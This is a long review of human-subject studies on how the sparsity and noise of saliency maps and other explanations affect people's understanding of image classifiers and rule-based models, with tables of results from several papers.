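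The formula also gives faint marks little weight because it squares the scores. Adding a haze at 0.1, rather than 0.5, lowers the Gini index from 0.80 to 0.51, but the similarity is still 0.98. A viewer who followed the formula would seem to be filtering out faint noise even without trying to.

One fault can be more harmful than the other even when similarity is equal, because the viewer is choosing between labels. Suppose the object is a windmill whose tower and sails cover 10 cells each, and the sparse map leaves out the sails. The alternative label might be "tractor", for which the viewer expects 20 marked cells elsewhere in the picture, or "lighthouse", for which the viewer expects only the tower to be marked. The table shows the viewer's belief in "windmill" if both labels are equally likely beforehand and $\lambda$ is 5, a value chosen for the example.

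| Map shown | Gini index | Belief in "windmill" over "tractor" | Belief in "windmill" over "lighthouse" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tower and sails, clean background | 0.80 | 99% | 81% |
| Tower and sails, haze at 0.5 | 0.13 | 85% | 74% |
| Tower only | 0.90 | 97% | 19% |

Omitting the sails from the map hardly matters when the alternative is elsewhere in the picture, but it leads the viewer to the wrong answer when the alternative also has a tower. The haze does moderate harm in both cases, so the theory doesn't imply that either noise or omission is generally worse. It does imply that a faithful map can mislead, since the viewer would make the same mistake if the network had recognised the windmill by its tower alone.

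### Maps that cover too much or too little

Zhao, Li and Berger (2023), in *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations*, tested how people react to noisy and incomplete maps. They asked 90 people whether Grad-CAM maps aligned with an object in a picture. Each trial showed nine versions of one map with different cut-offs or colour ranges, and participants selected every version they thought captured the object. A third saw heatmaps, a third contour lines, and a third masks that showed only the pixels above a cut-off.

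On average, participants accepted 3.59 of the nine versions when the map covered most of the object but spilled far beyond it, and 2.41 when the map lay mostly inside the object but covered little of it. People also seemed to mind missing parts more than extra marks in Mohseni and colleagues' data. But the instructions may explain some of the difference in acceptance here, because they told participants to check that the marks covered most of the object, mostly stayed within it, and included its most characteristic parts. Two of these criteria penalise omissions and only one penalises spill.

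The study also contains the best evidence for mental filtering. People accepted more versions when a map overlapped the object better, and the number they accepted rose with overlap almost twice as fast for heatmaps and contours as for masks. Zhao and colleagues infer that viewers used the extra detail to discount less important regions, which a mask doesn't allow. For one picture of a polar bear, a participant who saw masks accepted three, while one who saw heatmaps accepted six of the nine, apparently ignoring dimmer marks around the bear and a dark gap at its waist. If so, viewers fill in missing parts as well as filter out extra ones.

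This explanation is still inferred from participants' choices, because they weren't asked what they had ignored. Another possible explanation is that the nine masks differed from one another more than the nine heatmaps did, since raising a mask's cut-off deletes pixels, whereas changing a heatmap's range only recolours them. Fewer of the masks would then fit the object, however viewers interpreted them.

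Even on the favourable reading, people seem to have discounted dim regions, whereas the specks on a gradient map can be as bright as the marks on the object. Zhao and colleagues also found that participants accepted fewer versions of maps with high entropy, which roughly means that the scores vary a lot instead of falling into clearly high and low regions. The effect was strongest for maps that covered too much. People tolerated a simple blob that was too large, but were less likely to accept a complicated pattern that included the object.

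The cut-off people found most acceptable depended on what was wrong with the map, so no single degree of sparsity suited every map. When maps were shown as masks or contours, people favoured higher cut-offs for those that spilled beyond the object and the lowest cut-off for those that already covered too little of it. These preferences reflect only how plausible the maps looked, because people compared them with the object and not with what the network had used.

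### Recognising a picture from the part a map keeps

In these experiments, viewers could see the whole photograph and fill in whatever the map left out. In *Interpretability is in the eye of the beholder*, Müller, Thoß and colleagues instead showed people only the most important 5% of each picture and covered the rest in black. The 60 pictures showed objects (lighthouses and windmills), indoor scenes (offices and dining rooms) and landscapes (deserts and wheat fields).

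The visible 5% came from one of four sources. Two were Grad-CAM and XRAI, methods used to explain a ResNet-152 network. XRAI computes Integrated Gradients and then scores whole regions of the picture. The other two were the recorded gaze of an earlier group of 25 people and the outlines those people drew around the areas they considered most relevant. In each trial, participants read a label, then saw the fragment and decided whether the two matched.

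Twenty-four people took part in each of two experiments. In the first, a wrong label could come from any other class, so people could often answer by exclusion. A dark square might be a computer screen, but it was hardly part of a desert. The second experiment prevented this by always using the most similar class, such as "windmill" for a lighthouse. These are its error rates:

| Source of the visible 5% | Objects | Indoor scenes | Landscapes |
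|---|---|---|---|
| Gaze | 4.0% | 6.2% | 12.9% |
| Drawings | 4.2% | 9.0% | 10.4% |
| Grad-CAM | 15.0% | 6.0% | 15.0% |
| XRAI | 7.5% | 16.2% | 19.4% |

All these fragments are equally sparse, each with a Gini index of 0.95 if visible pixels count as 1 and hidden ones as 0. Yet people made nearly four times as many errors on objects with Grad-CAM's fragments as with those from gaze or drawings. Müller and colleagues inspected the pictures and noticed that Grad-CAM often kept the lower part of a lighthouse or windmill and hid the more distinctive top. In indoor scenes, XRAI tended to select chair seats, table legs or dark screens, while Grad-CAM often selected the dishes on a dining table. This is good evidence for one version of the second claim, that a sparse map can drop the part of the object people most need.

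Afterwards, 32 of the participants rated from 1 to 10 how well each fragment depicted its label, and the ratings followed the same pattern. For objects, drawings averaged 9.7 and Grad-CAM 6.7. People can apparently judge quite well whether a fragment helps them recognise something, which is easier than judging whether a map has helped them understand a network.

The gaze fragments were often separate blobs, but people did as well with them as with the more compact drawings, with overall error rates of 7.7% and 7.8%. The network did much worse with the gaze fragments. For objects, its five most likely answers included the correct class for 35% of the gaze fragments and 80% of the drawings. Viewers can therefore put scattered pieces together, at least when each piece is a recognisable patch of photograph. This ability probably has limits, as Müller and colleagues describe a 2021 study by Lu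 and colleagues in which people classified pictures more accurately from connected regions than from pixelated ones.

The task measures whether people can recognise the contents of a picture, which they can normally do without a map. Müller and colleagues had no group who saw complete pictures, and they note that their results don't show whether maps are useful. If a map left out the top of a windmill, people outside the laboratory would still recognise the windmill in the photograph, but they could conclude that the network had ignored the sails.

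### Misreading coloured words

People can also misread a map whose marks are clear. The best evidence comes from text, where a saliency map colours each word according to its score. In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) gave random scores to the words in 150 sentences from reviews. They asked 50 people to rate how important a given word was to the model, on a scale from 1 to 7, and collected 7,500 ratings. The colour already showed the answer, so anyone reading the map literally would have used only the colour.

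Colour had by far the largest effect on the ratings, but word length and sentiment also affected them. Longer words got higher importance ratings, up to about eight letters, perhaps because they had larger coloured boxes. Words with strong positive or negative sentiment also got higher ratings, which suggests that people were partly rating what they would have found important themselves. This fits the idea that viewers already expect a map to show certain things.

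People also judged colours relative to one another. A word with the same score got a lower rating if it ranked lower within its sentence, and some participants commented that they were comparing shades. If people read image heatmaps the same way, a method that brightens the strongest marks could make the others seem less important even if their scores stay the same. Some comments also suggested that people saw a fundamental difference between a very pale word and one that looked uncoloured, although their scores were nearly equal. Setting a small score to exactly zero might therefore change how a viewer reads the map more than the size of the score would suggest.

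Some of these effects replicated more consistently than others. Schuff and colleagues repeated the study with 25 German speakers and a fact-checking task, and ran it in English with real Integrated Gradients scores. Word length had an effect in all three studies, but a word's rank had an effect only in the two English ones. Replacing the colours with bar charts removed the effect of word length, so at least that distortion comes from the display, not the scores.

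Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023) examined whether the colouring of nearby words affects how important a word seems, in *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*. They collected importance ratings for words in Wikipedia sentences. Of the participants, 64 saw random scores and 36 saw scores from SHAP, a method that divides the model's output among the words. With random scores, a moderately coloured word seemed more important if the word to its left was more strongly coloured and the two formed a phrase, as in "New York". If the neighbour was unrelated, a stronger colour on it made the word seem less important. With SHAP scores, the influence within phrases came from the word on the right instead.

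The neighbour effects were weak. In the experiment with random scores, the test statistic was 581 for a word's own colour and at most 1.5 for the neighbours, and two of the three significant effects only just passed the usual threshold. Jacovi and colleagues say the study proves only that such effects exist for coloured English text.

Something similar could happen in pictures. A faint mark on a dog's ear might look more important if the rest of the head is bright, and less important if there is a bright speck on the grass beside it. An experiment could test this by marking pictures at random, varying the specks around a particular region, and asking people how important that region was to the classifier. If the ratings stayed the same as the specks increased, that would be much more direct evidence of mental filtering than any of the studies above provide.

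## Experiments that vary how much an explanation shows

Most studies of saliency maps compare whole methods, which differ in much more than sparsity. Some experiments instead vary the amount of information shown and keep other factors as constant as possible. Nearly all of these use written rules or tables of named features, so their results apply only partly to images.

### Longer and shorter rules

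Narayanan, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?*, gave people explanations written as decision sets, which are lists of if-then rules. One rule might be that a grumpy alien wants dairy or vegetables when it rains. Participants read the rules, a few facts about an alien and a recommended meal, and decided whether the meal fitted the rules. The aliens were fictional, so participants couldn't answer from prior knowledge. In a parallel version, the aliens were ill and the system recommended medicines.

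The researchers wrote the rules by hand so that they could control their length and content. They varied the number of lines from 2 to 10 and the number of terms in each conclusion from 2 to 5. They also varied how often each condition appeared and how many new concepts the rules introduced. For example, one line might define "windy" as "coughing or checking the news", and a later line might give a rule for windy days. In half of the versions, the researchers left out the definition and used the full phrase wherever it applied.

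Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) repeated the experiments with two more tasks in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*. In one, called output prediction, people predicted the recommendation from the rules. In the other, they judged whether changing one fact about the alien would change whether the recommendation was right. The two papers had 452 and 367 participants, not counting people who failed the practice questions. The table shows how many seconds each change to the explanation added to the time people took to answer correctly.

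| Change to the rules | 2018, meals | 2018, medicines | 2019, meals | 2019, medicines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One more line | 3.8 | 3.3 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| One more term in each conclusion | 1.3 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| One more new concept | 8.4 | 4.6 | 5.9 | 6.0 |
| Concepts spelled out instead of defined | −15.3 | −11.8 | −7.9 | −13.0 |
| One more repetition of each condition | 2.4 | 2.1 | 0.9 | 1.9 |

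Complexity slowed people down, but some kinds slowed them much more than others. Repeating a condition had little effect, and in 2019 the effect was not statistically significant. The researchers had expected definitions to save time, but people were faster with fewer, longer lines than with more, shorter ones. The number of items in an explanation is therefore a poor guide to how much effort it takes to read.

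Participants were mostly less satisfied with explanations that took them longer to use. In the 2018 study, lengthening an explanation from 2 lines to 10 lowered satisfaction ratings by about 1.4 points on a ten-point scale. In the 2019 study, the same change raised difficulty ratings by 0.4 points on a five-point scale, while going from one new concept to five raised them by 0.7 to 1 point. Lage and colleagues note that faster workers earned more per hour, so participants may have disliked long explanations partly because they lowered their hourly pay.

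Both papers conclude that these changes had little effect on accuracy. The 2019 results support this, since none of the changes had a significant effect. If anything, people were slightly more accurate with more lines.

The 2018 results are harder to interpret. Narayanan and colleagues give the effect of each extra line on accuracy as −0.012 for meals and −0.017 for medicines. They call the analysis a logistic regression, which would mean that eight extra lines lowered accuracy by about three percentage points at most. But their p-values are far too small for a logistic regression with this many answers. The p-values fit a linear regression with an accuracy of around 75%, which would mean that eight extra lines lowered accuracy by about 9 points for meals and 14 for medicines. If the regression was linear, going from one new concept to five raised accuracy by 9 points for meals and 17 for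 medicines, even though it slowed people down. Only the two effects for medicines remain statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. The researchers suggest that harder material sometimes makes people think more carefully.

The instructions probably also hid some of the effect on accuracy. Both studies told people to put accuracy before speed and excluded those who made mistakes during practice, so a harder explanation would mainly make people answer more slowly.

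These experiments support the premise that useless material takes effort to read. Participants needed only the lines that matched the facts about the alien, so the extra lines were a bit like marks on pixels that the classifier ignored. But people don't read a picture line by line, so we can't use the seconds per line to estimate how much effort a stray mark on a heatmap takes. The rules were also the whole system, so the long and short versions were equally faithful to it, while a трimmed heatmap and the full one may not be equally faithful to the classifier. Less effort also may not mean better understanding, since the 2019 study found that shorter rules saved time and pleased people but didn't make their answers more accurate.

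### Fewer visible features

The best evidence that a shorter explanation improves understanding comes from *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018). In a series of preregistered experiments, 3,800 participants estimated home prices with the help of models that made identical predictions. The models differed only in how many input features they had and whether participants could see their workings.

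People who saw the workings of a model with few features were better at predicting its output. Because the models behaved identically, showing fewer features lost no information about what the model would do. The result supports the weaker claim for sparsity, that the sparser of two equally faithful explanations is preferable.

It is uncertain how far this carries over to heatmaps. To predict a price from a visible model, a person has to weigh each feature and combine the results, so removing a feature saves mental arithmetic. People don't read heatmaps by multiplying and adding pixels. The features also had names and obvious meanings, whereas a bright pixel means little without its neighbours.

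Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found that better prediction of the model didn't lead people to follow it more closely when doing so would have helped them. People who could see the model's workings were also worse at noticing and correcting for its sizable mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to deal with. This second result compares seeing the workings with not seeing them, so it doesn't show that people catch more errors with a short explanation than with a long one. It does suggest that an explanation can distract people from the case in front of them, and a heatmap might do the same if viewers study the map instead of the photograph.

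*Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations* (Dinu, Bigham and Kolter, 2020) tested whether such results hold for a different task. The researchers asked 796 people which of two models would predict the prices of new Airbnb listings more accurately. Participants saw each model's prediction and error for one listing, along with a bar chart of the features that mattered most. One model was trained on New York listings and the other on Los Angeles listings. The researchers tested both on New York listings, so the New York model was always the right answer.

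The number of bars varied from 1 to 19, and the bars came from one of four sources. Two were ridge and lasso regression, simple models that add up weighted features, so their weights served as the explanation. The third was SHAP, applied to a more complicated model. The fourth was a placebo, a chart of random numbers.

In this study, "sparse" describes the input data. The dense data had 19 numerical features. The sparse data had eight more, mostly categories such as room type, which the researchers turned into columns of mostly zeros. The sparse condition therefore did not give people a shorter explanation. The table shows the percentage of correct answers and the difference in measured accuracy between the two models.

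| Source of the bars | Correct, dense data | Correct, sparse data | Accuracy gap, dense data | Accuracy gap, sparse data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random placebo | 49.5% | 60.2% | not given | not given |
| Ridge | 55.1% | 46.7% | 0.01 | 0.14 |
| Lasso | 54.1% | 54.3% | 0.01 | 0.15 |
| SHAP | 52.6% | 69.5% | 0.20 | 0.36 |

People with the placebo got 54.8% right overall, although their charts contained no information. Dinu and colleagues suspect that these participants simply chose the model with the smaller error on the listing shown, despite instructions not to. That strategy gives the right answer for five of the ten dense examples and six of the ten sparse ones, which closely matches the placebo scores. The fair baseline for sparse data is therefore 60%, not 50%. Against that baseline, SHAP raised accuracy by about 9 points, while people with the ridge charts scored 13 points lower than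 people with random bars.

The ranking of the explanations also reversed. Ridge did best on dense data and worst on sparse data, while SHAP did best on sparse data. The researchers conclude that how well an explanation works depends on the data, not just on how simple it is. They may be right, but some comparisons were easier than others. The two ridge models for dense data were almost equally accurate, so there was little difference to detect. The two SHAP models for sparse data differed in accuracy much more than any other pair, which may explain part of SHAP's success but can't explain why ridge did worse than the placebo.

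Varying the number of bars tests sparsity more directly, because it changes how much of the same explanation people see. This had no detectable effect (estimated coefficient 0.02, 95% interval −0.03 to 0.06). But if the coefficient is the effect of each extra bar, the interval is wide enough that someone who gets 50% right with one bar could get anything from 37% to 75% right with nineteen. The result therefore doesn't contradict the finding that people predict a model's output better when the model has fewer features, and choosing between two models is a different task. Bar charts of attributions are more like saliency maps than rules are, but a chart of nineteen labelled bars is still very different from a map of a thousand pixels.

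### Showing more than a heatmap

The clearest case in which a larger explanation did better is also the one that used pictures. In *One Explanation is Not Enough*, Shitole, Li and colleagues (2020) divided each picture into 49 patches and searched for the smallest sets of patches that, shown alone, kept the classifier's confidence at no less than 90% of its original value. For about 80% of the ImageNet pictures, they found such a set covering at most a fifth of the picture.

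About 30% of the pictures had several of these sets, even when any two sets could share at most one patch. A sparse map of any one set would make that region look necessary. This is a real example of the problem with the classifier that used 60 grid cells equally.

A structured attention graph shows up to three of the sets together. Below each set, the graph shows the set again with one patch removed, along with the classifier's resulting confidence. More patches are removed until the confidence falls below 40%. In a picture of a goldfinch, for example, a viewer can see which patches have little effect on the confidence when removed and which cause a large drop.

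Sixty engineering students took part in the main study, with one group given graphs and two given heatmaps. For each of ten pictures, they saw two copies with different parts covered and predicted which one the classifier would more confidently give the original label. The graph group got 8.6 out of 10 right on average, while the heatmap groups got 5.4 and 5.3, hardly better than guessing. People with graphs were more confident when they were right, but people with heatmaps were about equally confident whether they were right or wrong.

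*From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021), a retrospective on this research, reports that the graphs took about 70% longer to read than heatmaps. An earlier design was even slower. People spent much of their time matching the patches in the question to those in the graph, so the researchers added arrows. When a viewer clicks on one of the two copies, the arrows appear and point to the most similar parts of the graph. They cut the time by 30% and raised accuracy from 66% to 86%.

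The retrospective describes the earlier design as a failure because it didn't improve people's performance. This is a little surprising, since people averaged 57% correct with no explanation. Shitole and colleagues also found that people given a version without the interactive feature did significantly better than those given either heatmap. The arrows made a large difference without removing anything from the graph. Reducing effort did go with better understanding here, but the reduction came from guiding people through the material rather than trimming it.

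Another 20 students saw only the top level of the graph, which had the sets of patches but not the copies that showed what happened when a patch was missing. They answered faster than people who saw the full graph but got significantly fewer questions right.

This study tells us more about saliency maps than the studies of rules do, because it used photographs and a neural network. But the size of the gain probably depends on the test. The questions were about covered pictures, and the graph displays the classifier's confidence for such pictures. According to the retrospective, the test also focused on pictures for which several sets of patches were enough, and those are the pictures for which a single heatmap leaves out the most. The result suggests that several sparse maps with confidence values can be more informative than one heatmap. It doesn't support using maps made of specks or haze,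 because each region in the graph is compact and clean.

### The right amount depends on the task

Nofshin, Brown and colleagues (2024, *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning*) used simulated users to predict which properties of an explanation would help with which task, then checked the predictions on people. Each simulated user was a small decision tree that made a decision after at most two yes-or-no tests of the input and the explanation. It was trained on ten examples of each task. The researchers also made a version that combined only the two features with the largest scores, to imitate someone with little time or patience.

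Each explanation gave a score to every feature. The researchers made each explanation as faithful as they could within its constraints. Some explanations had no constraints, while others had to be sparse (many scores of exactly zero), stable (scores that changed little between similar inputs), or both. The researchers disguised the set-up as another story about aliens, in which the explanation was advice from an "alien researcher". Of 287 recruits, 156 passed the comprehension checks, which left about ten people for each combination of task and explanation.

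In one task, participants had to decide whether a doctor had used a forbidden trait, called glow, to diagnose an alien. Glow often had a small influence on the diagnosis, which the sparse explanations could show as zero. People with the faithful explanations did significantly better than those with the sparse ones. Many participants learned to treat a score of exactly zero as "not used" and any other score as "used", which fits the premise that viewers assume blank regions were not used. One person with sparse explanations noticed that glow was at zero even in examples where the doctor had broken the rule, and began to doubt the advice.

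This result should carry over to pictures fairly well, because it doesn't depend on arithmetic. People can't find weak evidence in an explanation that leaves it out. *From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations of Image Classifiers* describes a network for detecting COVID-19 in chest X-rays that could classify some patients using only characters printed on the image. A map that kept only the marks on the chest would look better but hide this fault.

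In another task, participants judged whether a change to one measurement would raise or lower an alien's risk score. People shown stable explanations did better than people shown sparse ones, but not necessarily because they used the explanations. They learned good strategies that didn't rely on the explanations, such as working out from the training examples which measurements raised the score. The researchers suggest that stable explanations were easier to ignore because they didn't change from case to case.

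The output prediction task was the fairest test of sparsity, because the researchers chose a model that a sparse explanation could describe as faithfully as a full one. Without time pressure, they found no difference between sparse and full explanations. Under time pressure, the simulated users did better with sparse explanations, but the real participants overall showed no significant difference. Real participants did significantly better with sparse explanations ($p < 0.01$) only when the researchers limited the analysis to the better-performing half of each group.

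That leaves about five people per group, and discarding the weaker half of every group makes the remaining scores look more consistent than they were. The test questions also favoured the expected result, because the researchers deliberately included some that simulated users had answered correctly only with the favoured explanation. Nofshin and colleagues suggest that time pressure could explain why earlier studies disagree about the value of short explanations. This is sensible and fits the rule experiments, in which people took longer over complex rules but often still answered correctly. However, this study is too small to establish it.

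### Whether anyone has varied sparsity alone

Nobody seems to have varied only the sparsity of one method's maps of one network and tested how well people understand the classifier. Such a study may exist in an appendix, where papers on new methods sometimes put their human experiments. Several studies come close, but they also change something else or measure something other than understanding.

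Zhao and colleagues varied the cut-off on individual Grad-CAM maps, which changes how much of the same map people see. But they asked people which versions fitted the object, so their results concern plausibility. They also gave people a standard questionnaire about mental workload, but only after everyone had seen all the cut-offs, so we can't tell from the answers which cut-off was easiest to read.

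Bhusal's raters compared sparser and denser maps made with the same method, but from differently trained networks. *SPADE* (2023) also changes the network being explained, comparing maps of a neuron before and after heavily pruning part of the network. In *Disentangling Hallucinations* (2026), 200 people looked at maps made by one attribution method, with or without an extra processing step, and tried to identify the object each map was for. This comes closer to testing whether sparser maps help people because it measures whether they read the map correctly, but the design doesn't vary the number of marks while keeping their positions fixed.

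The output prediction task with the aliens is probably the closest match, although it used a few numbers instead of a picture. Even there, making an explanation sparse also changed the scores that weren't deleted. In one example, the faithful scores were −1.00, −0.96, 0.60 and 0.50, and the sparse ones were −4.00, 0, 0 and 2.00.

An experimenter could isolate sparsity better by taking one map per picture and raising every score to a power before displaying it. This keeps the marks in the same places and preserves their ranking by score, so a deletion test gives the same result for every version. On the hazy map of the 100-cell grid, squaring the scores fades the haze from 0.5 to 0.25 and raises the Gini index from 0.13 to 0.30. Using the fourth power instead raises the index to 0.60. Separate groups could each see one version and predict how the classifier would label copies of the picture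 with parts covered. If the groups with sparser maps predicted better, a change in the network or the arrangement of the marks could not explain it.

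## Tasks with a right answer

The most direct way to test whether people have learned anything about a classifier from a map is to ask them a question and mark the answer. They might be asked which label the classifier gave, how often it is right, or which part of the picture it relied on. Most researchers who have done this compared whole methods rather than sparsity alone, but some of the maps they compared differ greatly in sparsity.

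### Pruning a network for a single picture

The usual drawback of pruning is that the saliency map explains a different classifier from the original. *SPADE* tries to avoid this by pruning a temporary copy of the network for one picture only and computing the map from that copy. The original network stays in use.

The method first makes altered versions of the picture, with different crops and colours and with random sections blanked out. It runs them through the original network and records the inputs $X_i$ and outputs $Y_i$ of each layer $i$. It then looks for a sparse set of weights that reproduces those outputs as closely as possible:

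$$\tilde W_i = \underset{\|W\|_0 \,\le\, K S}{\arg\min}\; \|W X_i - Y_i\|_2^2$$

Here $K$ is the size of the layer, $S$ is the share of its weights that may remain, and $\|W\|_0$ counts the weights that aren't zero. A single unit in a network often responds to unrelated things, such as car parts and cat paws. If the picture shows a car, pruning should remove many connections that matter only for cats. The copy needs no retraining. The most careful version of the method takes about 16 minutes per picture, and the fastest takes about 3 seconds.

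To test the maps on a flaw whose location they knew, the researchers pasted emoji into some of the training pictures, changed the labels of those pictures, and trained a ResNet-50 network a little longer. The network then classified a fox with a heart emoji as a goose. A correct map for this prediction should rank the heart's pixels above all others. The score, called AUC, is the chance that a random pixel from the emoji ranks above a random pixel from elsewhere, so a random map gets 50% and a perfect one gets 100%.

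| Saliency method | AUC, original network | AUC, pruned copy |
|---|---|---|
| Vanilla gradient | 87.9% | 96.2% |
| Integrated Gradients | 89.6% | 96.1% |
| LRP | 90.8% | 99.2% |
| LIME | 90.7% | 95.5% |
| Guided Backpropagation | 95.7% | 97.1% |
| Average of all ten methods tested | 91.0% | 96.6% |

These are large gains for maps that were already fairly good, and they don't depend on anyone's idea of what the network should use. But the pictures were designed so that the evidence was a small, compact patch, and removing marks elsewhere is safest in that case. *SPADE* acknowledges that it is unclear how well the result applies to pictures where the evidence is more spread out.

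The researchers also tested a fast version of the method on ordinary pictures by restoring or deleting pixels in order of importance. The average scores improved only slightly, from 44.2 to 47.2 for restoring pixels (higher is better) and from 10.6 to 9.8 for deleting them (lower is better). LIME's maps got worse on both tests. Its score for restoring pixels, by far the highest before pruning, fell from 73.2 to 65.4.

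All three tests use only the ranking of the pixels, so their scores don't measure how sparse the maps are. The results show that a sparser network can give a more accurate map, but they don't show that sparser maps are more accurate.

### What the volunteers in that study saw

The human study in *SPADE* asked volunteers to look at neuron visualisations, not to use these saliency maps. Neuron visualisations are artificial pictures of what a unit in the network responds to. Software makes each one by repeatedly adjusting an image to strengthen the unit's response.

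The researchers took 100 photographs that an ordinary ResNet-50 had mislabelled. For both the true label and the network's answer, they used Score-CAM, a relative of Grad-CAM, to find the region of the photograph that most supported the label. They kept only photographs in which the two regions didn't overlap. A volunteer then saw the photograph, both regions and a visualisation of the output unit for one of the labels, without being told which label. The volunteer had to say which region activated the unit, or that they couldn't tell.

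Twenty-four volunteers gave 746 judgements:

| | Visualisation from the original network | Visualisation from the pruned copy |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the same region as Score-CAM | 56.7% | 69.8% |
| Chose the other region | 20.4% | 17.8% |
| Undecided | 22.9% | 12.6% |
| Agreed with Score-CAM, when they chose | 73.6% | 79.9% |

Success rose by 13.1 points. Roughly 7.6 of those points came from fewer undecided volunteers, and the other 5.5 from better choices by those who did choose. If all the undecided volunteers had guessed and half had guessed right, the increase would have been about 8 points.

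If the judgements were independent and evenly split between the two kinds of visualisation, the overall rise would be nearly four standard errors, and the rise in agreement among those who chose an answer would be less than two. This is good evidence that the pruned visualisations made volunteers more willing to answer, but weaker evidence that they made the answers more accurate. Each volunteer gave about 31 judgements on average, so the judgements were not independent and the true uncertainty is larger than in these estimates.

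The right answer is also less certain than it was with the emoji, because it comes from another saliency method, Score-CAM. A volunteer who disagreed with Score-CAM may have been right about the network. But the researchers computed the Score-CAM regions on the original network, so the higher agreement isn't a result of using the same pruned copy for the question and the answer.

### Learning to predict a classifier

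Asking people to predict a classifier's output is a more direct test of understanding. In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2022), Colin, Fel and colleagues reported the largest such experiment covered here, with 1,150 participants. They removed the maps before testing because they wanted people to learn a rule from the maps, not read the answer off them.

In each of three training sessions, participants saw five pictures and the classifier's answers, usually with saliency maps, and then predicted its answers for seven new pictures without maps. Separate groups saw different kinds of map. One group saw no maps, and a control group saw maps of what stands out visually in the picture, computed without the classifier.

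Each of the three classifiers chose between two labels. One told huskies from wolves by the background (snow or grass), and participants had to discover this. Another told two families of leaves apart, probably by fine features such as the veins or edges. The third often confused kit foxes with red foxes. For the huskies and wolves and for the foxes, the researchers made sure the classifier was wrong on half the pictures, so that people couldn't do well just by naming the animal.

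The table gives the percentage of correct predictions for huskies and wolves in the first and last sessions. The other columns show usefulness over all three sessions, defined as each group's accuracy divided by the accuracy of the group without maps.

| Maps seen in training | Dogs, first session | Dogs, last session | Usefulness, dogs | Usefulness, leaves | Usefulness, foxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
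| None | 55.7% | 62.9% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Control | 53.3% | 61.4% | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Vanilla gradient | 53.9% | 73.3% | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Gradient times input | 65.8% | 67.9% | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Integrated Gradients | 67.4% | 73.2% | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad | 68.7% | 78.0% | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Occlusion | 71.0% | 78.1% | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| Grad-CAM | 77.6% | 84.1% | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |

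(Occlusion covers one patch of the picture at a time and records how the classifier's output changes.)

Colin and colleagues call SmoothGrad the most useful method because it was the only one that did significantly better than no maps on both the dogs and the leaves. But Grad-CAM did much better than SmoothGrad on the dogs and only slightly worse on the leaves, so its average over those two tasks is higher (1.22 against about 1.17). No method helped significantly with the foxes.

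The vanilla gradient and SmoothGrad are the most interesting pair for studying noise, since SmoothGrad is an averaged version of the vanilla gradient. On the dog images, SmoothGrad gave a significant benefit but the noisier vanilla gradient did not. On the leaf images, the two were equally useful.

Colin and colleagues suggest that this depends on the size of the features the classifier uses. A vanilla gradient map breaks a large area such as snow into many small marks, so the viewer can't easily tell whether the classifier relied on the whole area or on several small details. Averaging joins the marks. The features of a leaf are already small, so averaging has less to fix, and the maps from Grad-CAM and occlusion may be too coarse to show them.

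If this is right, applying a cut-off to the noisy map of a husky wouldn't help much, because it would only reduce the number of specks on the snow. The viewer would need the marks to form a recognisable area, even if that meant marking more pixels.

The experiment doesn't establish this explanation, though it is plausible. With about 30 people in each group, SmoothGrad's 12-point advantage over no maps on the dogs was only just significant ($p = 0.034$). Its advantage over the vanilla gradient was about 8 points, which would almost certainly not be significant under the same test.

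The gap also shrank as people saw more pictures. The SmoothGrad group was 15 points ahead of the vanilla gradient group after the first session, but only 5 points ahead after the last. By then, the vanilla gradient group was 10 points ahead of people without maps. People in this group may have needed more examples to see the pattern in their noisy maps, which would mean that noise slowed learning more than it prevented it.

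Colin and colleagues also tested whether simpler maps were more useful, measuring complexity by how well a map compressed as a JPEG file. On the dogs, the methods with simpler maps were generally more useful. On the leaves, the result was inconclusive, and complexity couldn't explain why every method failed on the foxes. A large, smooth blob compresses well, so a low complexity score indicates smoothness more than it indicates a high Gini index. The correlation is also based on only six methods.

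The researchers also found no relation between speed and usefulness across the methods and tasks. On the leaves, the Grad-CAM group took about 155 seconds in total and the SmoothGrad group 269, though the two kinds of map were almost equally useful. This is some evidence against the premise that people who spend less effort on a map understand the classifier better.

For the foxes, the researchers suspect that no map would have been enough. A saliency map shows which parts of an image the classifier used. Even if it marks only the ears for both species, the viewer still doesn't know whether their shape, size or colour decided the answer. To check this, the researchers compared the regions that the maps marked for the two labels in each task. The more alike those regions looked, the less useful the maps were.

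### The sparsest maps and the best predictions

Kares and colleagues included sparsity among the measures they compared with people's answers, but they appear to have interpreted the sparsity measure backwards. Correcting this changes one of their conclusions.

Besides answering questions on trust and satisfaction, participants judged how accurately a ResNet-50 network labels pictures. For each of 12 kinds of object, they saw three pictures with saliency maps. They estimated what percentage of pictures of that kind the network labels correctly, then said which of six further pictures it would label correctly. The researchers also calculated seven mathematical measures for the maps.

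They conclude that Guided Backpropagation did best overall on the measurements, leading on four of the seven, while Grad-CAM helped people most. They credit Grad-CAM with the best sparsity because it had the lowest value on a measure called Sparseness. The measure comes from Quantus, a software toolkit whose documentation defines it as the Gini index of the absolute scores, following Chalasani and colleagues, so a higher value means a sparser map.

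| | Gini index | Entropy | Average error in estimated accuracy | Wrong predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.43 | 10.5 | 18.1 points | 37% |
| LIME | 0.56 | 10.1 | 21.3 points | 40% |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.81 | 9.3 | 20.3 points | 39% |

On this reading, Guided Backpropagation gave the sparsest maps and Grad-CAM the least sparse. Entropy is lower when the score is concentrated on fewer pixels, and it ranks the three methods in the same order, which supports this reading. The reading also fits how Guided Backpropagation and Grad-CAM work. If it is right, Guided Backpropagation would be best on five of the seven measures.

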